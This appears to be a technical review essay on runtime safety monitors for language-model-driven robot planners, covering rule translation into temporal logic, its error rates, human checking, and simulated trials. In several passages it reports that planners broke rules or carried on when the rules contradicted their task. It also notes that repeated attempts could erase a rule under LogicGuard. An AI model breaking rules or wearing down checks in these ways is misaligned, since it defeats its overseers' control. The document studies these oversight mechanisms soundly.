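*LabGuard* implements the first six steps for laboratory rules. One example, a rule for hydrochloric acid, is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." The acid releases chlorine gas from sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. A language model translates this rule into six fields.

| Field | Value in the example | Use in the monitor |
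|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | Selects the check function |
| Substances | HCl, NaClO | Identifies what to track |
| State predicate | The destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance | Gives the condition to test |
| Action scope | Pour, transfer, mix | Determines which actions trigger the check |
| Severity | High | Sets the priority in the log |
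| Intervention | Block | Gives the verdict on a breach |

The original sentence mentions no containers, and its only verb is "mix". A robot mixes liquids by pouring one into another, so a monitor that checked only for an action named "mix" would miss the dangerous step.

An ordinary program, the compiler, then uses the constraint type to pick a function from a fixed library, finds the substances in a registry, and stores any thresholds as parameters. While the robot works, the monitor runs only for actions in the rule's scope. If the controller proposes to pour acid into a beaker, the monitor looks up the beaker's contents, finds hypochlorite on the acid's list of incompatible substances, and blocks the action. No language model runs inside the control loop, so any translation error is at least already present in the compiled rule before the robot starts, and people can inspect the rule then.

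*LabGuard* does not simulate reactions, so the lookup catches only pairs of substances that someone has entered in the registry. The compiler rejects translations that name an unknown substance or need a check that the library lacks. Rejecting them is safer than running a broken check, but a rejected rule is not enforced until someone repairs it.

To train and test the translator, the project collected 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 hazard statements from the chemical database PubChem, 50 that experts wrote for robot controllers, and 20 from chemical safety references. Rewording expanded them to 812 examples in 15 constraint types. Five annotators with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed every rule and rewording and settled disagreements by majority vote.

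### How well the translated rules performed

In its main test, *LabGuard* leaves one of the four groups of sources out of the training data, translates the rules from that group, and repeats this for the other groups. The best version, which combines a fine-tuned model of eight billion parameters with pattern matching for substance names, scored 79.4 F1 on action scope. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of listed actions that belong in the scope with the share of actions in the scope that the model listed. Only 23.1% of this version's predicates exactly matched the annotators'.

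Some mismatches are harmless, since "80 < temp" means the same as "temp > 80". But even a looser score, which gives credit for partly matching text, was only 36.7 when the rules came from an unfamiliar source, as a hospital's own manual would be. The score was 87.5 when the training data included rules from every source.

The paper's abstract reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% "after monitor compilation". The results table shows that both rates were measured with monitors, first compiled from a model's translations before fine-tuning and then from the same model's translations after it. The untuned model was a weak baseline, because simple pattern matching led to a rate of 34.2% and a larger untuned model to 32.4%. The table has no row for a robot without monitors, so the drop does not measure the effect of adding them.

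These events also come from the safety layer's own log. If a translation loses a rule, the layer may fail to record breaches of that rule, so a poor translator can look safer than it is.

A separate test does include a baseline without monitors. It replays 100 scripted scenarios, of which 70 are unsafe and 30 are safe.

| Monitors compiled from | Hazards caught, out of 70 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
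| Nothing (no safety layer) | 7 | 1 |
| Pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 41 | 7 |
| The annotators' own labels | 54 | 4 |

Translated rules clearly help here. But seven hazards were counted as caught even with no safety layer, which is odd and suggests that monitors may also be getting credit for some hazards that never needed stopping.

The fine-tuned model's monitors missed 29 hazards. Sixteen were of kinds that the library could not check, such as reactions that give off heat, so even the annotators' correct labels missed them. The other 13 were missed because of translation errors. The monitors caught 41 of the 54 hazards that correct labels caught, or about three-quarters, though *LabGuard* describes its models as approaching the result of correct labels. Adding pattern matching for substance names improved the translation scores without catching any more hazards.

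According to the paper's failure analysis, errors are concentrated in the predicates, but the action scope matters more because the library function and the registry supply much of the missing detail once the right check starts. In the replay, the predicates were much less accurate when the rules came from unfamiliar sources, yet the share of hazards caught fell only from 58.6% to 58.2%. This result is consistent with the paper's explanation, but it may also mean that few scenarios depend on details such as the exact temperature limit.

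*LabGuard* also ran its monitors live in a laboratory simulator with a learned controller. The monitors changed at most 0.5% of control steps on any task, which would be two or three corrections in an episode of about 500 steps, the length in the paper's pouring test. Success in heating a liquid rose from 33.3% to 46.7%, but the results varied by more than ten percentage points between training seeds.

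In a pouring scenario designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. One component, a filter on joint positions, speeds and the workspace, cut them to 0.9 by itself. The filter's limits are fixed numbers in the code, not translated from written rules, so most of this improvement is not evidence about translation. All of these results come from simulation.

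### How a small slip changes a rule

*Plug in the Safety Chip* gives the example "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge." The system translates it as

¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer).

The U in this formula is the ordinary until, also called strong until, so the formula also requires that the fish be put away at some point. Suppose the robot's task is to wipe the table and there is no fish in the house. The robot breaks the formula even though it never touches the pie. The system's monitor would let it wipe the table, because fish might still appear, but would reject its attempt to finish, because a completed run has to satisfy every rule. Replacing U with the weak until, W, removes the requirement that the fish be put away.

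Grounding also changed the meaning by replacing "fish" with "salmon" and "fridge" with "freezer". A robot that put the salmon in the fridge, as the original sentence requires, would still not be allowed to pick up the pie.

Strong until is sometimes right, depending on what the speaker wants. "Stay out of the parking lot until you reach house 4" may well include an instruction to go to house 4. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses strong until for this pattern in its library for robot tasks, and notes that the corresponding pattern in a 1999 catalogue by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett uses weak until.

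The word "unless" causes similar errors. In an example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a model translated it as a simple "not" when the requirement meant "until a condition occurs". In another example, the model's translation required an output at the moment a mode began, although the original requirement did not.

Reversing an implication can disable a rule. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested a requirement that allows manual override except under two named conditions. Models often wrote this as "if neither condition holds, override is permitted." An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so this formula does not forbid override when either condition holds.

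The hospital could make the same mistake with the rule "The robot may use the lift except during a fire alarm":

- Wrong: G (¬fire_alarm → lift_permitted)
- Right: G (fire_alarm → ¬in_lift)

A monitor that enforced the wrong version would never keep the robot out of the lift during a fire, even though that version looks faithful to the sentence. Across six language models, only 17% of attempts at the override requirement were correct.

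### How often translators get the rule right

Schön and colleagues provide the most recent comparison. They scored translations with a program that tests whether two formulas are logically equivalent, so a correct translation counts even if its form differs from the reference. The first benchmark has 678 instructions for a robot that visits places, carries objects and takes photographs. The second has 1,992 sentences about five colours, with logical structures that do not occur in the training data. The third has 599 commands for a mine rover, worded by a language model. The table gives the percentage of correct translations.

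| Translator | Errands | New structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Small classifier trained for the task | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best fine-tuned local language model | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Best of 20 untuned local language models | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

The two large models ran only once each, in a remote data centre, while the others can run on a laptop. Both trained systems in the table did best on the mine rover. Its software fixes 36 propositions in advance, and its commands combine eleven families of rules. The hospital could restrict its rules in the same way.

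Even a translator with a high score can make errors somewhere in a whole rulebook. If errors are independent, a translator that is right 91% of the time has only a 15% chance of translating 20 rules without a mistake. At 97.2%, the chance is 57%. The scores also count every wrong formula equally, whether it is too strict and blocks allowed actions or too lax and misses violations.

Guaranteeing that the output is a valid formula does little to make the translation correct. The small classifier of Schön and colleagues chooses among predefined answers, so it cannot produce a malformed formula, yet a fifth of its translations of the errands were wrong. *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025) obtained the same guarantee by restricting a language model's output to a grammar, but found that accuracy was higher when the model was only shown the grammar in its prompt. Schön and colleagues also prove that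 a translator's accuracy cannot exceed the share of intended rules that its output format can express. The same limit applies to the 16 hazards outside LabGuard's library.

Requirements from real documents are less regular than robot commands. Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from software specifications and had six models translate each one into a formula five times. The models' single-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%. Developers have since released stronger models, but the kinds of error are still informative. Only two of the 450 formulas had incorrect syntax. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, in 29 a proposition was badly formulated, and in 23 the formula could be true even when the requirement was violated, so a monitor built from it would allow violations.

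Checking whether repeated translations agree is an unreliable test of whether they are correct. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate of the six models but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same rule in different forms. The models also agreed with one another when they wrongly reversed the implication. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model its propositions in advance and having a person inspect every formula that contains an implication.

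### Whether people can check the result

The last of the seven steps assumes that a person can recognise a wrong rule. *Plug in the Safety Chip* relies on someone who knows the formal language, and cites a finding by Greenman and colleagues that even experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), however, found that people often verify formulas incorrectly. It asked 62 adults, some recruited from formal-methods research groups, whether a specification would always make a robot team win a game of capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL with numerical signals and time limits. Participants were right 45% of the time on average (standard deviation 20 points), no better than guessing between yes and no. Familiarity with formal methods made a significant difference.

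Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve such judgements with active learning in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, but judging by the title, the task remained hard. Better notation may help more. In a study of 25 people, *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) found that readers understood a block-sorting task faster and more accurately when the formula was divided into levels. The analysis excluded participants who scored poorly on the objective questions, so it shows little about people who struggle with the logic.

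Ye and Yin's system translates the formula back into English instead of showing it to the user, who then accepts or corrects the restatement. In one example, a projector blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". A small model translated this as F[0,300] blind_closed, and the system restated the formula as the blind being closed at some point within 300 seconds. After a correction in plain English, the model changed the formula's "eventually" operator to "always".

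The method worked well on 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The strongest models levelled off at about 89% in a single attempt and reached 98.0% to 99.2% with corrections. Only telling a model to try again produced much smaller gains, so the content of the corrections mattered. A weak model could not always use them. On a delivery task with four constraints, one such model misread 15 minutes as 15 seconds and still omitted three constraints after ten rounds.

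In this experiment, another language model played the user, and "accuracy" meant that this simulated user accepted the formula. Experts reviewed 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629. Real users took part in 280 sessions and accepted a formula in 72.1% of them. The rate was between 92.5% and 100% for the four strongest models and 7.5% for the weakest. Ye and Yin acknowledge that a user's acceptance does not prove that the formula matches what the user intended.

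Software can also use the restatement to filter out doubtful translations. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) has a language model compare the restatement with the original sentence and withholds the formula if they match too poorly. One rejected formula scored 95 out of 100 for its logic but 40 for its time limits.

A restatement in English can be ambiguous. "The robot must not open the cabinet until a nurse scans a badge" describes both the strong and the weak version of rule B. The hospital can find out which version it needs by asking a nurse about a concrete case, in which the robot waits, nobody comes, and it leaves without ever opening the cabinet. If she says this is allowed, the rule needs weak until. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about LTL, tests three skills: judging whether a trace obeys a formula, translating formulas into English, and translating English into formulas.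 The nurse's task resembles the first but is easier, because she compares the trace with what she wants and doesn't have to read the formula.

### Hand-written and generated rules

Writing rules by hand makes the most sense when they are few and permanent. The hospital has four rules, each of which will apply to thousands of errands, so spending a day of an expert's time on each is reasonable. This care could prevent translation errors, which accounted for 13 of the missed hazards in LabGuard's replay. But even with correct labels, the replay had 16 missed hazards and four false alarms. Those failures came from the choice of available checks, so writing each rule more carefully would not remove them.

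Generated rules make sense where experts cannot write every rule by hand. A laboratory may have hundreds of pages of procedures, and a rover underground may receive a new instruction with no network connection and no expert nearby. In such cases, the alternative to an imperfect translation is often no check at all. If a cleaner tells the hospital robot to stay out of a corridor because the floor is wet, a translator that is right 97% of the time is far better than waiting for an engineer.

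Ambiguity weakens the case for both experts and models. *LTLGuard* (2026) lists requirements that each allow several plausible formulas with different meanings. An expert working alone can pick the wrong formula as easily as a model can, and only the person who made the rule can say which meaning was intended.

An expert can define the propositions, rule types and responses, while the model selects among them and fills in the details, much as SafeGate does with its hazard templates. The hospital can also limit the damage from a bad translation by letting generated rules add restrictions but never replace the hand-written ones. *Plug in the Safety Chip* joins its constraints with "and", so a faulty new rule cannot loosen the robot's existing rules. The faulty rule can still fail to give the protection the cleaner asked for, or conflict with another rule and leave the robot standing in front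 of a fire door.

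## Trials of monitors and planners working together

When a monitor refuses an action, it prevents a policy violation but leaves the task unfinished. The planner then has to find another way to complete the task, and its chance of success depends partly on the information that comes with the refusal. In trials, mostly in simulation, researchers have measured how often robots still complete their tasks under a monitor, how much time they lose, and how often the planner gets stuck.

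### Six responses to a breach of rule B

Suppose the planner proposes to open the medicine cabinet although no nurse has scanned a badge. The monitor can respond in six ways.

| Response | What happens at the cabinet | What the planner needs to receive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The robot stops and accepts no more actions | Nothing, but staff need the reason | The robot blocks the cabinet that a nurse has to reach |
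| Deny with an explanation | The door stays shut and the planner tries something else | The refused action and the missing condition | The planner proposes the same action again |
| Modify the parameters | Nothing useful, as no speed or force makes the opening legal | The values that the robot actually used | Later steps rely on the original values |
| Substitute another action | The robot waits beside the cabinet | That the robot waited and the door is still shut | The planner assumes that the door is open |
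| Demand a new plan | The planner discards its remaining steps | The current state, the rule, and any assumption that proved wrong | The new plan contains the same breach |
| Ask a person | The robot calls a nurse | Whether she scanned, refused or did not answer | Nobody comes, or she approves out of habit |

When the monitor lowers the robot's speed under rule C, the planner needs the new speed because a later step may depend on the arrival time.

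An edit automaton can replace one action with another, which causes problems if it does so without notifying the planner. If it replaces "open cabinet", for example, the planner will still mark that step as done and next send the robot's gripper towards a vial behind a closed door.

When a monitor denies an action, the planner needs to receive the unmet condition as well as the name of the rule. For example, if a robot may not open a cabinet because a badge scan is missing, a planner that receives this reason can call a nurse and wait. With only the rule's name, it might try the cabinet's other door.

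A check for consecutive repeated proposals can miss a loop that has other actions in between. For example, the planner might propose to open the cabinet, receive a refusal, drive to the nurses' station, find it empty, drive back and propose to open the cabinet again. A limit on refusals per rule would end the loop, provided the robot then does something sensible, such as calling for help and moving out of the way.

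### Denying an action and explaining why

*Plug in the Safety Chip* tested denying actions with an explanation in 2023. Its system, Safety Chip, combines all the rules into one automaton and tracks every predicate during and between actions. Before an action runs, the system works out which predicates would change and moves the automaton to match. It accepts the action if every change is legal and the automaton can still reach a state in which all the rules hold. When the planner proposes to finish, the automaton must already be in such a state.

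If an action fails the check, Safety Chip removes it and prompts the planner, a language model, for another. The planner would probably propose something similar if its prompt stayed the same, so the system has a language model write a short explanation of the refusal and adds it to the prompt. That model receives the rules in English, the actions so far, the refused action and the changes in the predicates. The explanation doesn't affect the check, so a bad explanation may waste a turn, but the check still blocks forbidden actions.

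In one example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet. One rule requires it to enter the living room before the bathroom, and another requires it to enter the bedroom before the living room. The planner first proposes the bathroom, and the monitor rejects it. The planner then follows the monitor's explanation and proposes the living room, which the monitor also rejects. The planner starts with the bedroom only after these two refusals because each explanation covers just one broken rule.

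In a longer example, a robot has to put a book on a shelf under ten rules. The task takes five actions without the rules and 17 with them, and the planner receives four refusals, two of them when it tries to finish. The explanation for the first of these two mentions an unvisited television and some undelivered mail, but omits a statue that the robot also has to visit. The robot has to visit the statue because it crossed the hallway on its way to another room. No step of the plan mentioned the hallway, so a monitor that checked only the named actions would have missed this duty.

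The main experiment used 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of domestic activities. Each task had five rules, and the researchers applied one to five of them at a time. They compared three agents, all using GPT-4: a planner with no rules, a planner with the rules in its prompt, and a planner with Safety Chip. One set of rules covered only visits to four rooms, such as the order and number of visits, and the other also covered handling objects. Experts checked and corrected the rules and translations in some cases and left them unchanged in others. The table gives percentages of runs.

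| Agent | Rooms: completed | Rooms: safe | Objects: completed | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
| Rules in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100 | 54 | 96 | 62 |
| Safety Chip, unchecked translations | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Safety Chip, translations checked by experts | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The planner with rules in its prompt nearly always completed the task but broke a rule in almost half of its runs. Wording the rules more clearly made little difference, so ambiguity was probably not the main problem. Safety Chip's lead grew as the number of rules increased.

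The 100% safety rate is unsurprising. The automaton that blocked unsafe actions also defined which runs counted as safe, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object, so a working monitor with a correct automaton should score 100%. The 98% completion rate is more informative, because it shows that the planner could usually find another way to finish a task after the monitor blocked an action. This was considerably easier, though, because every task was possible under its rules and the prompt contained the correct action sequence for the same task without them.

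Translation errors substantially lowered the completion rate. In the room experiment, it was 76% with unchecked formulas and 98% with checked ones. A mistranslated rule can forbid something the task requires, in which case the planner cannot complete the task whatever explanation it receives.

The researchers also ran two tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules each. The planner with rules in its prompt was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules, and in none with more than five. For a planner that wrote its plans as code, the share of safe runs fell from 70% to 40%. Safety Chip was safe in all runs and completed 98% of them, though the researchers assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. Safety Chip stopped without entering a forbidden state, while both other planners continued and broke the rules.

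### Recovery on unmanned aircraft

*A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, Linköping University, 2008) describes a system for unmanned helicopters that deliver food and medical supplies after a disaster. Its planner and monitor use the same temporal logic, so the planner can attach conditions to the steps of its plan for the monitor to check. For example, when a helicopter picks up a box with its electromagnet, the box must be attached within five seconds and stay attached for at least one second. The system can also analyse the plan and add the condition that the box must stay attached until the helicopter deliberately releases it.

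The monitor uses *formula progression*. For each new state, it evaluates the part of the formula that concerns that state and keeps the remainder for the next one. If the formula requires the box to be attached within 5 seconds and the box is still loose after 0.1 seconds, the remainder requires it to be attached within 4.9 seconds. Once the remainder reduces to "false", the policy has been violated regardless of what happens later, and the monitor reports the violation immediately.

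Each formula has its own recovery procedure, which can carry out emergency actions and correct the planner's assumptions. If a helicopter fails to take off with a carrier full of boxes, the procedure lowers the planner's estimate of how many boxes a helicopter can lift, the system collects the current state, and the planner starts again. Without that correction, the new plan could load the same number of boxes. In the hospital, the planner similarly assumes that a nurse is at the pharmacy. If it keeps that assumption after an unanswered call, every new plan will send the robot back to the cabinet.

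A monitor that reacts to every sensor reading can also trigger recovery when nothing is wrong. Kvarnström and colleagues show how to trade false alarms against delay within the formula itself. With the operators G and F, a speed limit T can take three forms:

- G (speed ≤ T) reports a breach after a single high reading.
- G F[0,τ] (speed ≤ T) reports one only if the readings stay high for longer than τ.
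- G (speed > T → F[0,τ] G[0,τ′] speed ≤ T) also requires the speed, once it has come down, to stay down for a period τ′.

Under rule C, if the hospital's monitor takes half a second to confirm that a person is near, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another half metre before it brakes. The monitor would then have to trigger at about 3.1 m from a stationary person instead of 2.6 m.

Checking the formulas took little computing power. On the helicopter's 1.4 GHz processor, 5% of capacity was enough to check 75 to 125 typical formulas ten times a second, even with the least favourable readings. Obtaining the sensor data took more. The researchers tested the system in real flights and in simulations that included the flight hardware, but they only simulated the deliveries because the winch was unfinished. They report that the monitor detected a variety of failures, but do not give a detection rate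 or the share of missions that recovered.

### A critic that learns rules from failed runs

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses a monitor to make the planner more successful. One language model proposes actions, and a program checks each of them against LTL rules. If an action breaks a rule, the program reports which one and the model proposes another action. After a run, a second language model, the critic, reads the whole trace and writes new rules for later runs. In Minecraft, for example, a new rule may forbid crafting a wooden pickaxe when the player already has one.

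On 100 simulated household tasks from the Behavior benchmark, the planner completed 47% alone and 72% with LogicGuard. The critic worked only on tasks the planner had failed, for up to two rounds, so those tasks received extra attempts. The comparison does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the extra attempts.

In Minecraft, the planner had to obtain a diamond, which requires a long series of tools. It succeeded in four of five runs alone, averaging 45.5 actions, and in all five with LogicGuard, averaging 35.8. The share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. The paper uses this share to measure safety, but many of the failures, such as mining with the wrong tool, are harmless.

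These results show that refusals can help a planner when the rules encode past failures. They are weak evidence about enforcing a hospital's policies, because all the LogicGuard runs used rules that the critic had written to improve performance. The system also deletes a rule once the planner has tried to break it more than a fixed number of times, so that a bad rule can't block the planner indefinitely. If the system treated rule B this way, any planner could gain access to the cabinet by repeating the attempt enough times.

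### Checking facts before irreversible actions

A monitor often lacks the information to tell whether an action is safe. For example, a hospital's badge reader may be offline, or a stock list may be out of date. Denying every uncertain action can stop the robot from working, but allowing them all can cause damage. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing the decision on whether the robot can undo the action.

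In their example, a robot maintains an unoccupied lunar base. A power unit has failed and needs a new module, but the spare listed in the inventory is broken. The only working modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The robot therefore needs approval from Earth, but Earth will soon set below the horizon.

The executor, which combines the monitor with the software that runs the actions, records each predicate as true, false or undecided. It applies different conditions to two kinds of action:

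- A reversible action may run if none of its preconditions is known to be false.
- An irreversible action may run only if all of its preconditions are known to be true.

Only measurements and replies from Earth can change this record. If the planner outputs that Earth has approved the removal, the predicate stays undecided. When the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, the executor withholds it and finds the set of measurements that would settle them in time using the fewest resources. A request to Earth takes about 308.5 seconds, so if Earth drops below the horizon 925 seconds into the mission, the robot has to send the request by about 616.5 seconds.

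The design also limits repeated proposals. A reversible action may rely on an unverified guess once. If the action fails, the robot must check the guess before the executor accepts another action that depends on it. If no series of measurements could settle an irreversible action's preconditions in time, the executor stops the mission in what the paper calls a *certified hold* and names the blocked action. The accompanying proof shows that no controller could have carried out that action safely with the information available to it, so staff learn more than they would if the robot had simply failed to find a plan.

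Huang and colleagues tested the design on a simulated rover, with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner. Over 58 runs, the planner proposed 19 irreversible actions with undecided preconditions, and the researchers inserted four more. The executor withheld all 23, and the robot took no hazardous action. In 36 runs under a permissive alternative, which allowed any action whose preconditions were not known to be false, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals, eight of which were hazardous.

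The study also measured the drawbacks of withholding actions. The table compares three sets of conditions, each tested in 27 runs across nine missions with unexpected faults or wrong records.

| | Verify before irreversible actions | Verify before every action | Allow unless known to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median time spent on measurements | 17.1 s | 22.8 s | 11.4 s |
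| Median number of planner calls | 47 | 59 | 35 |

Withholding irreversible actions did not lower the completion rate, but the median mission took about 24% longer than under the permissive conditions. The measurements account for only a few seconds of the delay. Much of it arose because the robot was in the wrong position to measure. In one delivery, the robot had already picked up the cargo when it needed to read a serial plate, which takes 5.7 seconds with an empty gripper. Putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes. The planner could have scheduled the reading before the pickup if it had been told earlier which facts the executor would require.

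These times exclude the planner's computing, because the researchers stopped the mission clock during each call to the language model. The calls took a median of 744 seconds per run under the selective conditions and 681 seconds under the permissive ones. A robot that has to wait for its planner would take much longer than the times in the table.

Enforcement sometimes helped the robot complete deliveries. In one delivery, another container already occupied the destination stand. Under the permissive conditions, the robot repeatedly released its cargo onto the stand anyway, and the cargo fell to the ground, where the robot could not pick it up. The robot completed two of nine runs under those conditions, compared with five of seven when the executor required a check of the stand first.

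Requiring proof before every action can leave the robot stuck. In a larger set of simplified simulations, 328 of 21,000 trials under the strictest conditions ended because the planner had used up its permitted calls. In nearly all of these, the executor lacked information about whether the gripper was empty or what it held. The robot had to put the object down to get this information, but the strict conditions did not allow it to do so without already having the information. When the researchers searched 30 such states exhaustively, they found no valid plan in 29. The selective conditions let the robot act on an unverified assumption and put the object down. When the sensors were accurate, none of the 21,000 trials under these conditions ended because the planner ran out of calls.

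Waiting for a person also slowed the repair that needed approval. The median successful run took 807 seconds when the robot waited for Earth and 694 when it did not. The robot can use part of the wait, for example to take out the failed module. In three runs, Earth refused and the executor stopped the mission with the working module still in place. Under the permissive conditions, the robot removed the working module before the refusal arrived in two of three such runs. In another test, the planner asked for approval 107 seconds too late, and the executor went into a hold without sending the request.

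The guarantee depends on correct measurements. In the rover simulation, 0.72% of sensed values were wrong. In the simplified trials, no hazardous actions occurred at error rates up to 2%, but at 5% they occurred in two of 1,000 trials. The errors in the simplified trials were independent, so the results do not cover a blocked camera that returns the same wrong value every time.

It also depends on how designers classify actions. In the lunar study, an action is irreversible if the robot cannot restore the earlier state. By that standard, opening the hospital's cabinet is reversible, because the robot can close the door again. Rule B exists because someone could take drugs from the cabinet while it is open. Driving down a corridor is also reversible unless the robot hits somebody on the way. A hospital would have to require verified preconditions for every action that could cause lasting harm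 to people, even if the robot can undo its own movement.

### Constraining or verifying the plan in advance

SELP, a 2024 planning system for robots that run on language models, avoids most refusals by applying the rules while the model writes the plan. It translates the instruction into several LTL formulas, groups those with the same meaning and picks a formula from the largest group. It then prevents the model from writing any step that would break that formula. For the hospital errand, the model would be unable to write "open the cabinet" before a step in which a nurse scans her badge.

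The robot then doesn't waste time on a plan that was illegal from the start, and the planner doesn't need an explanation of a refused action. But the formula constrains only the written plan, so, like a plan verifier, it misses later changes such as a nurse's absence. Safety Chip and the lunar executor can catch these changes because they check the state when the robot acts. The two approaches work together because constraining the plan leaves the monitor with fewer actions to refuse.

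*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a plan verifier with a monitor for agents that use software tools, such as airline booking systems. Soteria does not control robots, but its recovery method could apply to them. It verifies a branching plan in advance and shows the language model the remaining steps. If the monitor blocks a tool call, the model can look for another branch in the plan instead of improvising. If no branch is available, the model falls back on its own reasoning, with the reason for the block included in its prompt.

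The tests also update Safety Chip's comparison with rules in a prompt by using Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than GPT-4. Given the policy only as text, Opus still broke at least one rule in 18% of airline tasks. With Soteria, it broke none of the formal rules, and its task completion rose from 64% to 88%. An experiment with two smaller models isolated the monitor's effect by adding it to verified plans. Task completion rose from 54% to 60% for one model and stayed at 62% for the other, so blocking calls did not reduce completion.

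Results were worse on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks with files and documents. Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without Soteria and 18.6% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 16.3% to 9.3%, while the two other models completed at least as many tasks with Soteria as without it. These figures include finished tasks in which the model broke a rule.

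## Trials that inject violations and hazards

A planner may complete many errands without breaking a rule, so researchers usually test a monitor by creating violations themselves. They send the robot into a forbidden area, make it exceed a speed limit or put something dangerous in the scene, and count how often the monitor responds. The score depends heavily on which violations they choose. The table lists nine kinds, with examples from the hospital.

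| Kind of violation | Example | Information needed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action or place | The robot's route crosses the isolation room | The destination and a map with the room marked |
| Wrong order | The robot opens the cabinet before a nurse scans a badge | The trace of earlier events |
| Exceeded limit | The robot drives at 0.8 m/s beside a patient | Speed and distance, measured while it drives |
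| Failed outcome | The gripper closes but the vial stays on the shelf | The expected result and a sensor reading of the actual one |
| Change in the surroundings | A patient steps into the corridor during a drive | Detection of people while the action runs |
| Unmet obligation | The robot ends its task with the cabinet open | The state of the door and the fact that the task is ending |
| Harm from a combination of permitted steps | The robot fills a jug, then sets it down on a power strip | The properties of both objects and how they interact |
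| Missing information | A nurse asks for "the bottle" and nobody has said what is in it | A record of which relevant facts are unknown |
| Danger left behind after the task | The robot delivers a box and leaves it in a dark doorway | The final state and who will pass through later |

A monitor needs only a map to catch a route through the isolation room, and only one stored bit to record whether the badge was scanned. Catching a patient stepping into the corridor requires live sensor data. A monitor that checks each step separately will miss the jug on the power strip unless someone has written a rule about water and electricity. A monitor that can only allow or deny actions can't handle the request for "the bottle" properly, because the right response is to ask what the bottle contains.

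### Violations injected into a simulated mobile arm

Qin and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base, running 1,000 trials per method for each task. In half of the trials, the robot requested something it was not authorized to do, such as entering a forbidden zone or handling a restricted object. In the other half, the researchers could inject one of six equally likely violations after an authorized action had begun: too much force, too much speed, too many retries, a failed outcome, entry into a forbidden zone, or a person coming too close.

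Each trial used one of four sets of rules, called profiles, for different settings: a relaxed simulation, a restricted real robot, a space shared with people, and an audited test. All the trials ran in simulation, even those that used the "real robot" profile.

The researchers compared their system with five alternatives, including their own imitations of two published systems, RoboGuard and AutoRT. AutoRT uses a language model to screen proposed robot tasks against a written "constitution". The table gives percentages.

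| Method | Unauthorized actions intercepted | Runtime violations detected | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 33.4 |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5 | 35.1 | 58.0 |
| Imitation of AutoRT | 96.2 | 0 | 32.0 |
| Imitation of RoboGuard | 96.2 | 0 | 38.3 |
| Full system | 96.2 | 61.3 | 90.7 |

The fixed rules missed violations that depended on context, such as a missing human approval. The full system also missed some, letting through 17 unauthorized requests in one breakdown of 1,000 trials, in which the robot tried to use a registered skill outside the profile that permitted it. No method produced a false block. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear boundary between authorized and unauthorized actions in their simulation, and expect false blocks in real use.

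Detection rates during execution varied widely by type of violation. The full system detected 75.8% of failed outcomes, 73.5% of excessive speeds, 69.7% of exceeded retry limits and 68.8% of excessive forces. It detected 50.3% of entries into forbidden zones and only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The last figure has little to do with how well a hospital robot can detect people.

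### How the simulation decides what the monitor detects

Qin and colleagues call the part of their monitor that runs during an action the watcher. The simulation does not use sensor data to determine whether the watcher notices a violation. It makes a random draw, with a probability that the researchers set for each profile. Their second proposition derives the overall detection rate from these settings:

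detection rate = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of trials under profile i, and sᵢ is the probability of detection under that profile. The four profiles were equally common and had probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the formula gives 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.60. The measured rate of 61.3% therefore mostly reproduces an average the researchers had chosen.

They explain the small surplus by noting that a violation can last for several checks. If each check independently detects it with probability s, the chance of detecting it within k checks is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 0.3, three checks raise the chance from 30% to about 66%. But on a physical robot, successive checks often fail for the same reason. If a trolley hides a patient from the camera, for example, checking again a tenth of a second later rarely helps.

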